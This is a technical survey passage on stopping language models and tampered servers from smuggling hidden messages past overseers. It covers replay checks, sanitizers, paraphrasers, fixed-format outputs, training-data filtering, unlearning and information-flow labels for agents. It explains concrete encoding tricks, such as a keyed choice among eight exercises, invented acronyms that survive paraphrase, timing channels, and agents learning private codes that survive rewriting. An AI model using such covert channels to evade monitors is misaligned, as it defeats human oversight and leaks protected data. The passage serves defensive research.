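Counting unexplained bits in this way could also help verify international agreements on AI. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) proposes routing all of a data centre's traffic through a device that the other side controls. The owner would then have to show that declared computations predict randomly selected outputs well. The better the prediction, the fewer bits remain for sending out the results of undeclared work.

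### Always choosing the most likely token

An operator could avoid random draws by always outputting the most likely token. There would be no seed to protect, and anyone with a copy of the model could check the answers. Karvonen and colleagues used this approach to spot-check companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. But when two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one is output. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model, run this way 1,000 times on the same input, gave 80 different answers. A tampered server could still hide its choices in these near-ties.

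Removing randomness can make the leak worse when the sender is in the model's weights. Suppose a model gives two closing sentences probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, and a secret bit determines which sentence is more likely. If the server samples from these probabilities, a receiver who sees the sentence can guess the bit correctly 50.1% of the time. If the server always picks the more likely sentence, the receiver learns the bit with certainty.

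VALID's certificate depends on honest sampling. Deterministic output also breaks it, because the server produces the same text every time, however small that text's stated probability. Reusing one seed for every answer has the same effect. If a trusted party instead draws a fresh, unpredictable seed for each answer, the overseer can use replay to check that the sampling was honest, which supports the certificate.

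### When the replay repeats the message

Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. The same is true of any other secret the model knows. Suppose training has taught the health service's model to choose the closing sentence whose number encodes the diagnosis. The honest server ends the answer with sentence 13. The verification server has the same weights, context and seed, so it produces the same sentence. Every token matches and the calculated leak is zero, but the receiver learns all four bits.

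Someone who writes prompts can get the same result without changing the model. If they know the diagnosis, they can ask for an answer that ends with sentence 13 and post the answer where the receiver will see it. The answer will pass the replay because the server responded correctly. A per-secret certificate limits this sender, but at the medical threshold it allows hundreds of bits per answer.

### Seeds, timing and length

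The replay gives no protection if the server can pick the seed. The server could try seeds until one produced sentence 13, and the verifier would find no mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted source of randomness and a limited, recorded number of retries.

The paper is less consistent about whether users may choose seeds. Its threat model lets outside attackers choose them, but its trust assumptions rule this out, and it recommends that operators not let users set them. Barring users from setting seeds is safer, because a receiver who knows the seed can work out which tokens the verifier would accept, and so tell where the server made a choice. A user who can test seeds in advance could also look for ones that produce many near-ties.

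The proofs also assume that the server can communicate only through the text. Replay partly covers the length of an answer, because a token marks where the answer stops. If the log includes that token, the verifier can detect when a server has ended an answer too early.

Replay doesn't cover timing. If a server sends tokens one at a time and can make each arrive slightly early or late, it can add one bit per token. That is 100 bits in a 100-token answer, more than ten times what rounding noise allowed in the Qwen test. The order in which the server sends answers can carry information too. Ten answers that are ready together can go out in about 3.6 million different orders, enough to encode almost 22 bits.

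Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding or cutting them to standard lengths. The trusted gateway has to do this, since a tampered server would not. If the gateway holds each answer and releases it whole at a fixed time after the request, the server can convey at most one bit through timing, which is whether the answer is ready by then. But every user then waits as long as the slowest answer is allowed to take.

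## Can a trusted intermediary strip out a hidden message?

A trusted intermediary can remove a message hidden in a text's form, but not one hidden in its meaning. With encrypted messages, an intermediary can replace the form completely, and cryptographers have proved that nothing hidden there survives. Rewriting prose replaces the form less thoroughly. It breaks the hiding methods that come close to the entropy ceiling, because they depend on the text arriving unaltered, but simpler codes can survive.

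### Refreshing an encrypted message

Secure encryption uses fresh random numbers, so the same message has many encrypted forms. A sender can use this to hide a yes-or-no answer, encrypting the message repeatedly until the result has an even number of 1s for "yes" or an odd number for "no".

Some encryption schemes let an intermediary refresh an encrypted message without reading it. In ElGamal encryption, the sender picks a random number r and sends the pair (g^r, m · h^r), where m is the message, h is the receiver's public key and g is a public constant. The intermediary picks its own random number t and multiplies the two parts by g^t and h^t. The result is

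(g^(r+t), m · h^(r+t))

which is an encryption of the same m with r + t as the random number. Exponents wrap around like the hours on a clock. If t is equally likely to have any value, so is r + t, and nothing the sender hid in r survives.

Access control encryption, introduced in 2016, builds on this to control who can write to whom. Suppose a researcher on a secret project must not send anything to an intern. Everyone's messages go through an intermediary called a sanitizer, which processes each one and posts the result where all receivers can see it. Even if the researcher and the intern collude, the intern receives only a random value.

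The basic version uses a secret number that the sanitizer shares with permitted senders. Take arithmetic that wraps around at 17, and let the secret number be 5. A sender encrypts two numbers, the secret number and the message, say 11. The sanitizer picks a random s and computes an encryption of

(number supplied − 5) × s + message

For a permitted sender this is 0 × s + 11 = 11, so the message arrives intact. If a sender doesn't know the secret number and guesses 8, the result is 3s + 11, which is equally likely to be any of the 17 values. The encryption scheme allows arithmetic on encrypted values, so the sanitizer can do this without seeing the message. Real schemes use a different secret number for each receiver, and the numbers are so large that guessing is hopeless.

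The sanitizer learns when somebody sends a message and how long it is, but not its content or who sent it. The overseer must trust it to refresh every message and not to help the colluders, and must ensure that the sender has no other channel. *Unconditionally Secure Access Control Encryption* (2023) studies schemes whose security doesn't rely on limits to anyone's computing power. Its rule also covers groups of senders who pool their keys and groups of receivers who do the same.

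This method doesn't restrict what a permitted sender can say. A chatbot has to be allowed to write to its user, so the sanitizer would deliver its answer unchanged. The method suits agents that have no reason to communicate with each other, such as one that reads medical records and one that posts on a public website.

### Firewalls that face inwards

What if the user's own computer is the sender? Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015), consider a machine that an attacker may have tampered with in any way. A reverse firewall sits between that machine and the outside world and modifies the messages going in and out. It has to meet three conditions:

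- If the machine works properly, the firewall doesn't break the protocol (the agreed exchange of messages).
- If the machine is tampered with, the protocol is still as secure as it would be with an honest machine.
- Outsiders can't distinguish a tampered machine behind the firewall from an honest machine behind the firewall.

The last condition means that the machine can't leak anything through the protocol, at least to receivers with realistic computing power. In the terms used for VALID, it is a per-secret guarantee with an allowance of practically zero.

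The firewall needs little trust because it holds no secrets and sees only what passes over the network. An organisation can also chain firewalls from different suppliers, and only one has to work correctly. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz built firewalls for a protocol that lets two parties jointly compute any function of their private data. They also showed how to convert any protocol into one whose firewalls stop leaks to eavesdroppers. *Guarding the Signal* (Dodis, Magri and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to secure messaging.

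A tampered machine can also behave correctly until it receives one particular message, and then leak. Testing would almost never reveal this. The firewall therefore randomises incoming messages too, so that the trigger doesn't arrive in the form that sets off the leak.

In a commitment scheme, a sender locks in a value and reveals it later, as in a sealed bid. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz point out that no firewall can prevent the sender from leaking information to the receiver in such a scheme, because the protocol's purpose is to deliver the sender's value. A firewall that changed the value would break the protocol.

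### Leaving only one valid message

Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, do without an intermediary. Their example is online poker, where two players who secretly share information about their cards have a large advantage. Cryptography can replace the dealer, but cheating players can hide messages in the random numbers it needs.

Their solution is to use up the randomness before the game starts, in an opening phase where players exchange random values, some in sealed physical envelopes. Cheating players can hide messages in this phase, but nobody has any cards yet, so they have nothing to tell each other that they couldn't have agreed on beforehand. Once play begins, each action a player chooses has exactly one valid message, which the other players can check. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game. Checking an answer against its seed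 uses the same principle.

The envelopes give each player a secret that an accomplice can't know in advance, as long as at least one honest player contributed to it. The players must also be unable to communicate outside the protocol. Lepinski and colleagues mention winks, coughs and the timing of messages as channels that their method leaves open.

The protocol guarantees only that players can't communicate more than the rules of the game already allow. In poker, for example, a player may replace any subset of their five cards, and everyone sees which ones. There are 32 subsets, so the choice can carry up to 5 bits.

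*Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti) replaces the envelopes with a mediator that re-randomises every message. Its motivating example is a radio spectrum auction in which bidders used their bids to signal to each other. If the mediator is corrupt, bidders can collude again, but the protocol still protects the privacy of honest bids and the correctness of the result. A player can also signal by quitting. Someone who can quit in any of 16 rounds, or not quit at all, can send one of 17 signals, or about 4 bits. VALID's abstentions create a similar channel.

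### What carries over to prose

Refreshing works on encrypted messages because the encrypted forms of a message make up a precisely defined set, and the intermediary can draw from that set regardless of which form the sender chose. Prose has no equivalent operation because nobody can define the set of texts that mean exactly the same as a given answer, let alone draw from it evenly.

A trusted language model that paraphrases the answer is the nearest substitute. Imagine an ideal one, whose output depends only on the meaning of the original. Write Q(y|m) for the probability that it expresses the meaning m as the text y. For any secret, the probability of y is an average of Q(y|m) over the meanings the sender might choose, so it can't exceed the sum of Q(y|m) over all of them. Adding this up over all texts gives 1 for each meaning. The formula for maximal leakage then gives

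leak ≤ log₂(number of meanings the sender can choose from)

The bound doesn't grow with the length of the paraphrase, and it holds even if the server doesn't sample honestly, because a tampered server can still choose only among the available meanings. But the paraphraser has to make its own random choices honestly. It also has to read every answer in full, so an operator must trust it with far more than it would a sanitizer or a reverse firewall.

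### Eight equally good options

Suppose a patient asks the health service for a form of moderate exercise, and eight are equally suitable:

| Number | Exercise | Number | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Walking | 100 | Rowing |
| 001 | Cycling | 101 | Hiking |
| 010 | Swimming | 110 | Skating |
| 011 | Dancing | 111 | Tennis |

The sender wants to transmit 101 and shares the key 011 with the receiver. Writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they match gives 110, the code for skating, so the service recommends skating. A paraphraser can turn "You could try skating a few times a week" into "Skating several times weekly would suit you", but it can't turn skating into tennis and remain faithful, so the receiver still gets all three bits. With a fresh key for every message, each exercise comes up one time in eight, so the overseer has nothing to detect.

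This choice can carry at most three bits. Motwani and colleagues prove a related limit, that the capacity left after ideal paraphrasing is at most the entropy of the answer's meaning. If an honest service would recommend walking half the time and divide the rest equally among the other seven options, that entropy is 2.4 bits. A sender who has to match those frequencies can't send more than that on average.

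This is far less than the 67 bits that 100 tokens of Llama 3's chat answers can hide, but a message can be spread over several answers. Five answers are enough for a four-digit number, and 43 are enough for a 128-bit key. At ten answers per second, sending the key takes 4.3 seconds. Real answers also contain more than one free choice. If the service recommends three of the eight exercises, it can list them in 336 ways, which is 8.4 bits. An intermediary that sorts the list alphabetically reduces this to 56 combinations, or 5.8 bits.

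The intermediary could remove the rest by choosing the exercises itself. It would add a random number from 0 to 7 to the sender's choice and wrap around, as it does when it adds t to r in an encrypted message. This closes the channel if the eight options are equivalent. But if the patient has a bad knee, swimming may be fine and tennis may not. The intermediary would need to know this to avoid giving bad advice, and if it did, it could nearly answer the question without the model.

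Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, describe the same difficulty with choices that are harder to paraphrase. A paraphraser may flag a large prime number in a piece of code as a possible message but be unable to generate another large prime to replace it. It may flag the order of two function calls but be unable to determine whether swapping them would break the program. Motwani and colleagues add that the order in which an agent does its work can depend on events the paraphraser never observes.

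### How much survives in practice

In an early test with models that are now long out of date, Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs that hid random bits in answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They usually had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the answers, then tried to recover the bits. Almost every method got fewer than 2 bits per answer through, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

Paraphrased answers to mathematics questions were nearly as good as the originals. On open-ended requests, the paraphrases scored 8% worse when GPT-4 judged them against reference answers. Paraphrasing GPT-4's answers with GPT-3.5 added about 5% to the cost, at 2023 prices, and about 50% to the waiting time.

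The estimate of 2 bits is less reassuring than it looks, partly because some of the methods hid few bits to begin with. One chose among 16 opening phrases and so hid only 4 bits. Roger and Greenblatt also didn't let the senders adapt to the paraphraser, because they assumed that an operator would train it after the model was finished.

Their most effective method put 30 bits into an invented acronym or name. A paraphraser that takes it for a real name will leave it unchanged. If the paraphraser and the receiver each independently spot the message with probability q, about 30 × q × (1 − q) bits get through on average, which is 7.5 bits when q is one half. A separate check for suspicious answers caught the crude version, but a version that avoided suspicion still got 2 bits through.

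In *Despite Instructions* (2026), pairs of agents running a model called Sol played games lasting many rounds and developed a private code for hiding information in updates about a public report. When another Sol agent rewrote the final updates from ten of these games, the receivers' success rate fell from 98.8% to 45%.

Part of that fall may come from damage to the content, and a defence that has to change the facts to work isn't much use to an honest reader. The researchers judged that only 28 of the 160 rewrites both started from an update the report supported and kept its facts. Among those 28, correct answers still fell from 28 to 12, so these codes depended heavily on wording.

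In three further games, the rewriting began with the first message. Some rewrites again changed facts, for example by turning available logs into logs under active review. The agents learned more slowly, and at round 20 all three pairs were behind their counterparts in games without rewriting. By round 60 they had reached success rates of 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, compared with 100% without rewriting. Success dropped when the researchers replaced the messages with standard replies or erased the receiver's memory of earlier rounds, which suggests that the agents had learned a code that survives rewriting. Three games is a small sample, but they are the relevant test for a service whose users can keep trying.

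Training the paraphraser might help the defender catch up. In the coin-toss experiment with code words, Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite messages so that the trusted reader would do as well as the receiver, without changing the receiver's answers. The rewriting nearly eliminated the gap between the two, mainly by putting the hidden information into words the trusted reader could understand. For an overseer, exposing a message this way may be even better than destroying it. But the training requires a suspected receiver to train against, and even a trained paraphraser could not translate a properly encrypted message.

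Overseers can also use paraphrasing as a test, as Anthropic has done for its models' written reasoning. Researchers train one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on paraphrases. If the first copy does better, the wording may have carried something useful. Anwar and colleagues warn that this test can miss a code that survives paraphrasing, and can give a false positive if the paraphraser drops a legitimate step of the argument.

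### Forms and templates

Structured data makes exact refreshing possible again. Suppose the model fills in a form with five fields. It could hide almost 7 bits in the order of the fields, since there are 120 possible orders, and more in the spacing. An intermediary can copy the five values into a new form with a standard layout, which removes everything except the values. The intermediary can also round numbers, because each unnecessary decimal place can hold another 3.3 bits.

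The limit on the leak is then just a count of the possible messages:

| What the model may output | Possible messages | Largest leak |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight exercises | 8 | 3 bits |
| Three of the eight, in alphabetical order | 56 | 5.8 bits |
| One of 1,000 prewritten leaflets | 1,000 | 10 bits |
| Ten tokens of free text | About 128,000¹⁰ | 170 bits |

These limits hold for any sender, even a tampered server that picks its own random numbers, as long as the intermediary also fixes the timing and counts a refusal as one of the possible messages. They don't require a guide model or an estimate of normal behaviour. Adding even one free-text field, such as "comments", would undo most of the benefit.

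Limiting the number of possible outputs also limits honest answers. A model that can only pick one of 1,000 leaflets can't tell a patient anything that isn't in a leaflet, and its choice conveys at most 10 bits about the patient's question. The leaflets can be long and well written, since a trusted author prepares them in advance. This works for a service with predictable questions, but works badly for one whose users want help with their own documents.

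There is little evidence on how much usefulness a middle course would lose. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising answers that use an unusual example where a standard one exists, and enforcing coding standards that leave programmers fewer choices, but they didn't measure the effect on usefulness. In one of their experiments, the models had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, and the answers were relatively poor, but those models date from 2023 and were also trying to hide a message.

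Even very restrictive formats don't protect a small secret for long, since a service that answers only yes or no can leak a 128-bit key in 128 responses.

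## Can the information be kept from the sender?

An operator can keep some secrets, such as a password or a patient's record, from the sender by controlling what each agent reads. A sender that has never had access to a fact, or to any evidence of it, can't pass it on, however many bits its outputs can carry. Keeping knowledge out of a model's weights is much harder, because developers can't find every document that contains it and a capable model can work out some of what they removed.

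### Noninterference

Suppose a sender controls the health service's server and can hide four bits in each closing sentence. If the server never receives anything related to the patient's diagnosis, the receiver's chance of naming it stays at 1 in 16. The sender can still hide four bits, but only about something else.

Computer scientists call this condition noninterference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in 1982. As SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, explains it, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. Let w be any sequence of actions by the system's users, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the actions of users who handle secrets. The condition is that, for every w,

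what outsiders see after w = what outsiders see after purge(w)

A language model's output is random, so the condition has to apply to probabilities. It requires M(y|s) = M(y|s′) for every text y and any two secrets s and s′.

A per-secret guarantee with zero allowance achieves noninterference, meaning that the output doesn't depend on the secret. If M(y|s) ≤ G(y) for every text y and secret s, and both sides sum to 1 over all texts, then they must be equal for every text. VALID doesn't achieve this even at k = 0, because of its abstentions. Noninterference doesn't require a guide model. It also doesn't require honest sampling, as long as whoever picks the random numbers doesn't know the secret.

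Often the sender has only hints. If S is the secret, X is everything the sender has access to and Y is the output, a standard result called the data processing inequality says that

I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;X)

If a prescription in the prompt narrows sixteen equally likely diagnoses to two, the sender has three of the four bits needed to identify the diagnosis and can leak at most three.

### Filtering the training data

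A developer can remove a fact from the training data to keep it out of the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology knowledge related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. The stricter of their two filters dropped all flagged documents, 8.4% of the total in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage.

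They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where a model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and they showed no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred.

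A model can still learn from whatever a filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from scattered quotations in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and lost a little ability in biology.

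These are large reductions in skill across a whole field. A single short secret is harder to keep from the sender, because one missed sentence can reveal it.

### Removing knowledge after training

Developers may discover a secret in the data only after training a model, when training it again would be very expensive. Unlearning methods adjust the trained weights so that the model stops producing the unwanted knowledge. But the knowledge may remain in the weights and influence the model's choice of words, even if direct questions don't reveal it.

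Retraining can reveal whether this has happened. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. If the model recovers the facts left out of retraining, they were almost certainly still in the weights. On multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, where guessing scores 25%, the original model scored 57.6%. A widely used unlearning method called RMU reduced this to 28.7%, but retraining raised it to 54.6%. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a case where retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed.

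Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the few directions along which a model's internal activity varies most between texts. Many texts share these directions, so retraining on some facts restores others. Their method targets the remaining directions. Combined with two other recent techniques, it lowered the score to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%. The model lost almost no general knowledge.

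In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during the original training instead. They filtered out medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of those documents for one step that lowered the probability the model assigned to medical text. The table shows how much medical text it took to bring each model's predictions of medical papers back to the level of an unfiltered model. All the models had about a billion parameters.

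| Method | Retraining needed | Increase in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million tokens | 0.59 |

Suppression was about twenty times as resistant to relearning as document filtering alone, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the original training. These figures look far worse than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' test, probably because a model can relearn the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it relearns the facts.

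Unlike filtering, suppression and unlearning use the forbidden material to change the model's weights, so the weights still depend on it. A model that has learned to avoid a particular sentence can therefore reveal something about that sentence by avoiding it.

The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also trains the model on the forbidden material, but confines what it learns from that material to designated parameters that developers can later remove. On Wikipedia's biology articles, it balanced forgetting and retaining better than filtering did, but required more computation. Tests showed minimal leakage into the other parameters, but did not prove there was none.

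### Working out what is missing

Removing a fact doesn't help if the model can infer it. Wang, Niu and colleagues studied this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), using facts about Harry Potter characters. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may retain the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly.

Wang and colleagues scored how thoroughly unlearning broke such chains of reasoning, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete success. With one method on the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4, removing only the target facts scored 0.39. Also removing every supporting fact they had found raised the score to 0.999, but the share of questions about neighbouring facts to which the model gave its original answer fell from 93% to 20%. Removing just enough facts to cut every chain they had found scored 0.58 and preserved 84% of the neighbouring answers. Their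 search found no supporting chain for 7% of the target facts, although each had at least one.

The hints can also be spread over many documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a model trained only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris without seeing the distances again or reasoning in writing. More capable models can presumably make harder inferences of this kind.

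Whether removing a secret from the training data keeps it from the sender depends on the secret. Removing every copy of a random password is enough, because nothing else in the data implies it. But a fact about how a virus spreads may follow from much of a biology textbook, and removing the textbook would also remove biology that the developer wants the model to know.

### Using the guide model alone

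Developers build a guide model by selecting permitted texts, which is stricter than removing forbidden ones. An operator who deployed only the guide, without the larger model, would keep most forbidden information out of the deployed weights, provided nobody had trained the guide on the larger model's answers.

To measure how much quality this would lose, Emde and colleagues compared a small model with the large one on a toy task. Each model had to complete a string containing some characters, an instruction such as "sort" in code, and the correct result. The guide doesn't take prompts, so they trained a substitute in the same way on whole strings. Over 1,000 prompts, the small model produced valid strings 60% to 67% of the time, depending on prompt length, and the large model 91% to 93%.

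They did not repeat this comparison on medical questions. The small model may also have done worse because of its size and narrow training rather than because it lacked forbidden material. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were much larger and did no measurably worse on unrelated subjects. A large guide trained on a broad range of permitted text might therefore work well, but training it would cost about as much as training any other large model.

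### One record or a thousand

A medical model may need to learn from patient records without revealing any one of them. Filtering out the records would prevent the learning too. Differential privacy, which Cohen proposed for copyright, allows it. In its basic form, it requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in E) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in E)

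At ε = 0, a single record has no influence on the model, which is noninterference for that record. For larger ε, all the model's outputs together can leak at most about 1.44 × ε bits about the record's contents. An operator doesn't need to know which records are sensitive, because the limit applies to every record.

The limit on leakage grows with the number of records that contain the same fact. At ε = 0.1, a fact in one record can leak at most 0.14 bits, but a fact in 1,000 records can leak up to 144 bits, more than a 128-bit key. Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn what many records have in common, so it gives little protection to the name of a secret project that appears in thousands of company emails, or to a dangerous technique that thousands of papers describe. It also can't prevent inferences about a person from other people's records, such as inferring a hereditary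 disease from the records of several relatives who have it.

### Separating reading from writing

None of these methods helps if a prompt or a software tool supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models short passages containing the answers, and the models answered well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text largely prevented this, but the safeguard failed when the researchers also retrained the model. An overseer therefore has to control what each agent reads.

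The basic rule comes from military computer security. *SPA* (2026) explains that data carries a label for its sensitivity, and sensitive data must not flow to a destination that isn't authorised to receive it. Under this rule, the same agent can't both read patient records, or anything derived from them, and write to outsiders.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a programming language for agents that enforces such rules. Each value has a label, and the result of a calculation inherits the labels of everything that influenced it. A conversation with a model has a label too, so once a secret enters the conversation, every later reply counts as secret. A program can process the secret in a separate conversation to keep the main one public.

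Labels have to account for decisions as well as data. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL, an earlier system that marked a variable as secret only when the program changed it. A program could leave a variable unchanged if a customer's balance was high, then send an email only if the variable was unchanged. The email didn't contain the balance, but its arrival revealed that the balance was high.

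Their main theorem, which they checked by computer, covers every program in the language that doesn't deliberately relabel data. Take two runs that differ only in their secrets, and let μ₀(y) and μ₁(y) be the probabilities that an outsider sees the result y. Some runs never produce a result, for example because they break a rule and stop, so these probabilities may add up to less than 1. The theorem says that there is a distribution ω, with a total of at most 1, such that for every y

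μ₀(y) ≤ ω(y) and μ₁(y) ≤ ω(y)

If both runs always finish, both distributions must equal ω, and the outsider learns nothing. In the proof, the same ω works for all possible secrets, so it plays the same role as G in VALID with zero allowance. As with VALID, the only remaining leak is whether the run finishes, which reveals at most one bit per run.

The bits leaked in repeated runs add up, so 14 runs are enough to leak a four-digit number. CaMeL made this easy because its program for retrying failed runs was outside the part that tracked labels. Garby and colleagues moved the retries inside that part and had their agent practise on artificial data before it used the real data. An operator would still have to limit how often users can start new runs.

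The theorem holds even if the model writes malicious code, but it assumes that each reply depends only on the conversation the model receives. A tampered server that handled both the secret and the public conversation could carry information from one to the other, so the two need separate servers. The theorem compares runs of the same model, so it doesn't cover secrets in the weights.

An agent can still be useful under these restrictions. On a banking benchmark, Garby and colleagues' agent completed 75% of tasks with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its labels. CaMeL, which had more extensive rules, completed 67% without them and 38% with them. The benchmark's attacks are instructions planted in data, so the results don't measure resistance to covert leaks.

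### Secrets that some people need

Noninterference is too strict when a secret has to affect the output. A health service must use a patient's diagnosis to advise that patient, and the operator can label the answer so that only the patient receives it. An agent that books appointments at an outside clinic may also need to use the record, for example to choose which of eight kinds of appointment to request. If the operator releases only that choice, each booking leaks at most three bits. Garby and colleagues apply the same reasoning to untrusted data by letting a model choose an email's category from a short fixed list.

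Knowledge in the weights is harder to share selectively, because every user gets the same model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering out knowledge that has both legitimate and harmful uses, then storing it in a database that the model can consult only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could still get help with dangerous viruses, and the operator could use labels to keep the retrieved information out of other users' conversations. This approach works better for facts that a model can look up than for skills that it acquires only through long training on the subject. It also doesn't stop a trusted user from passing the information on.
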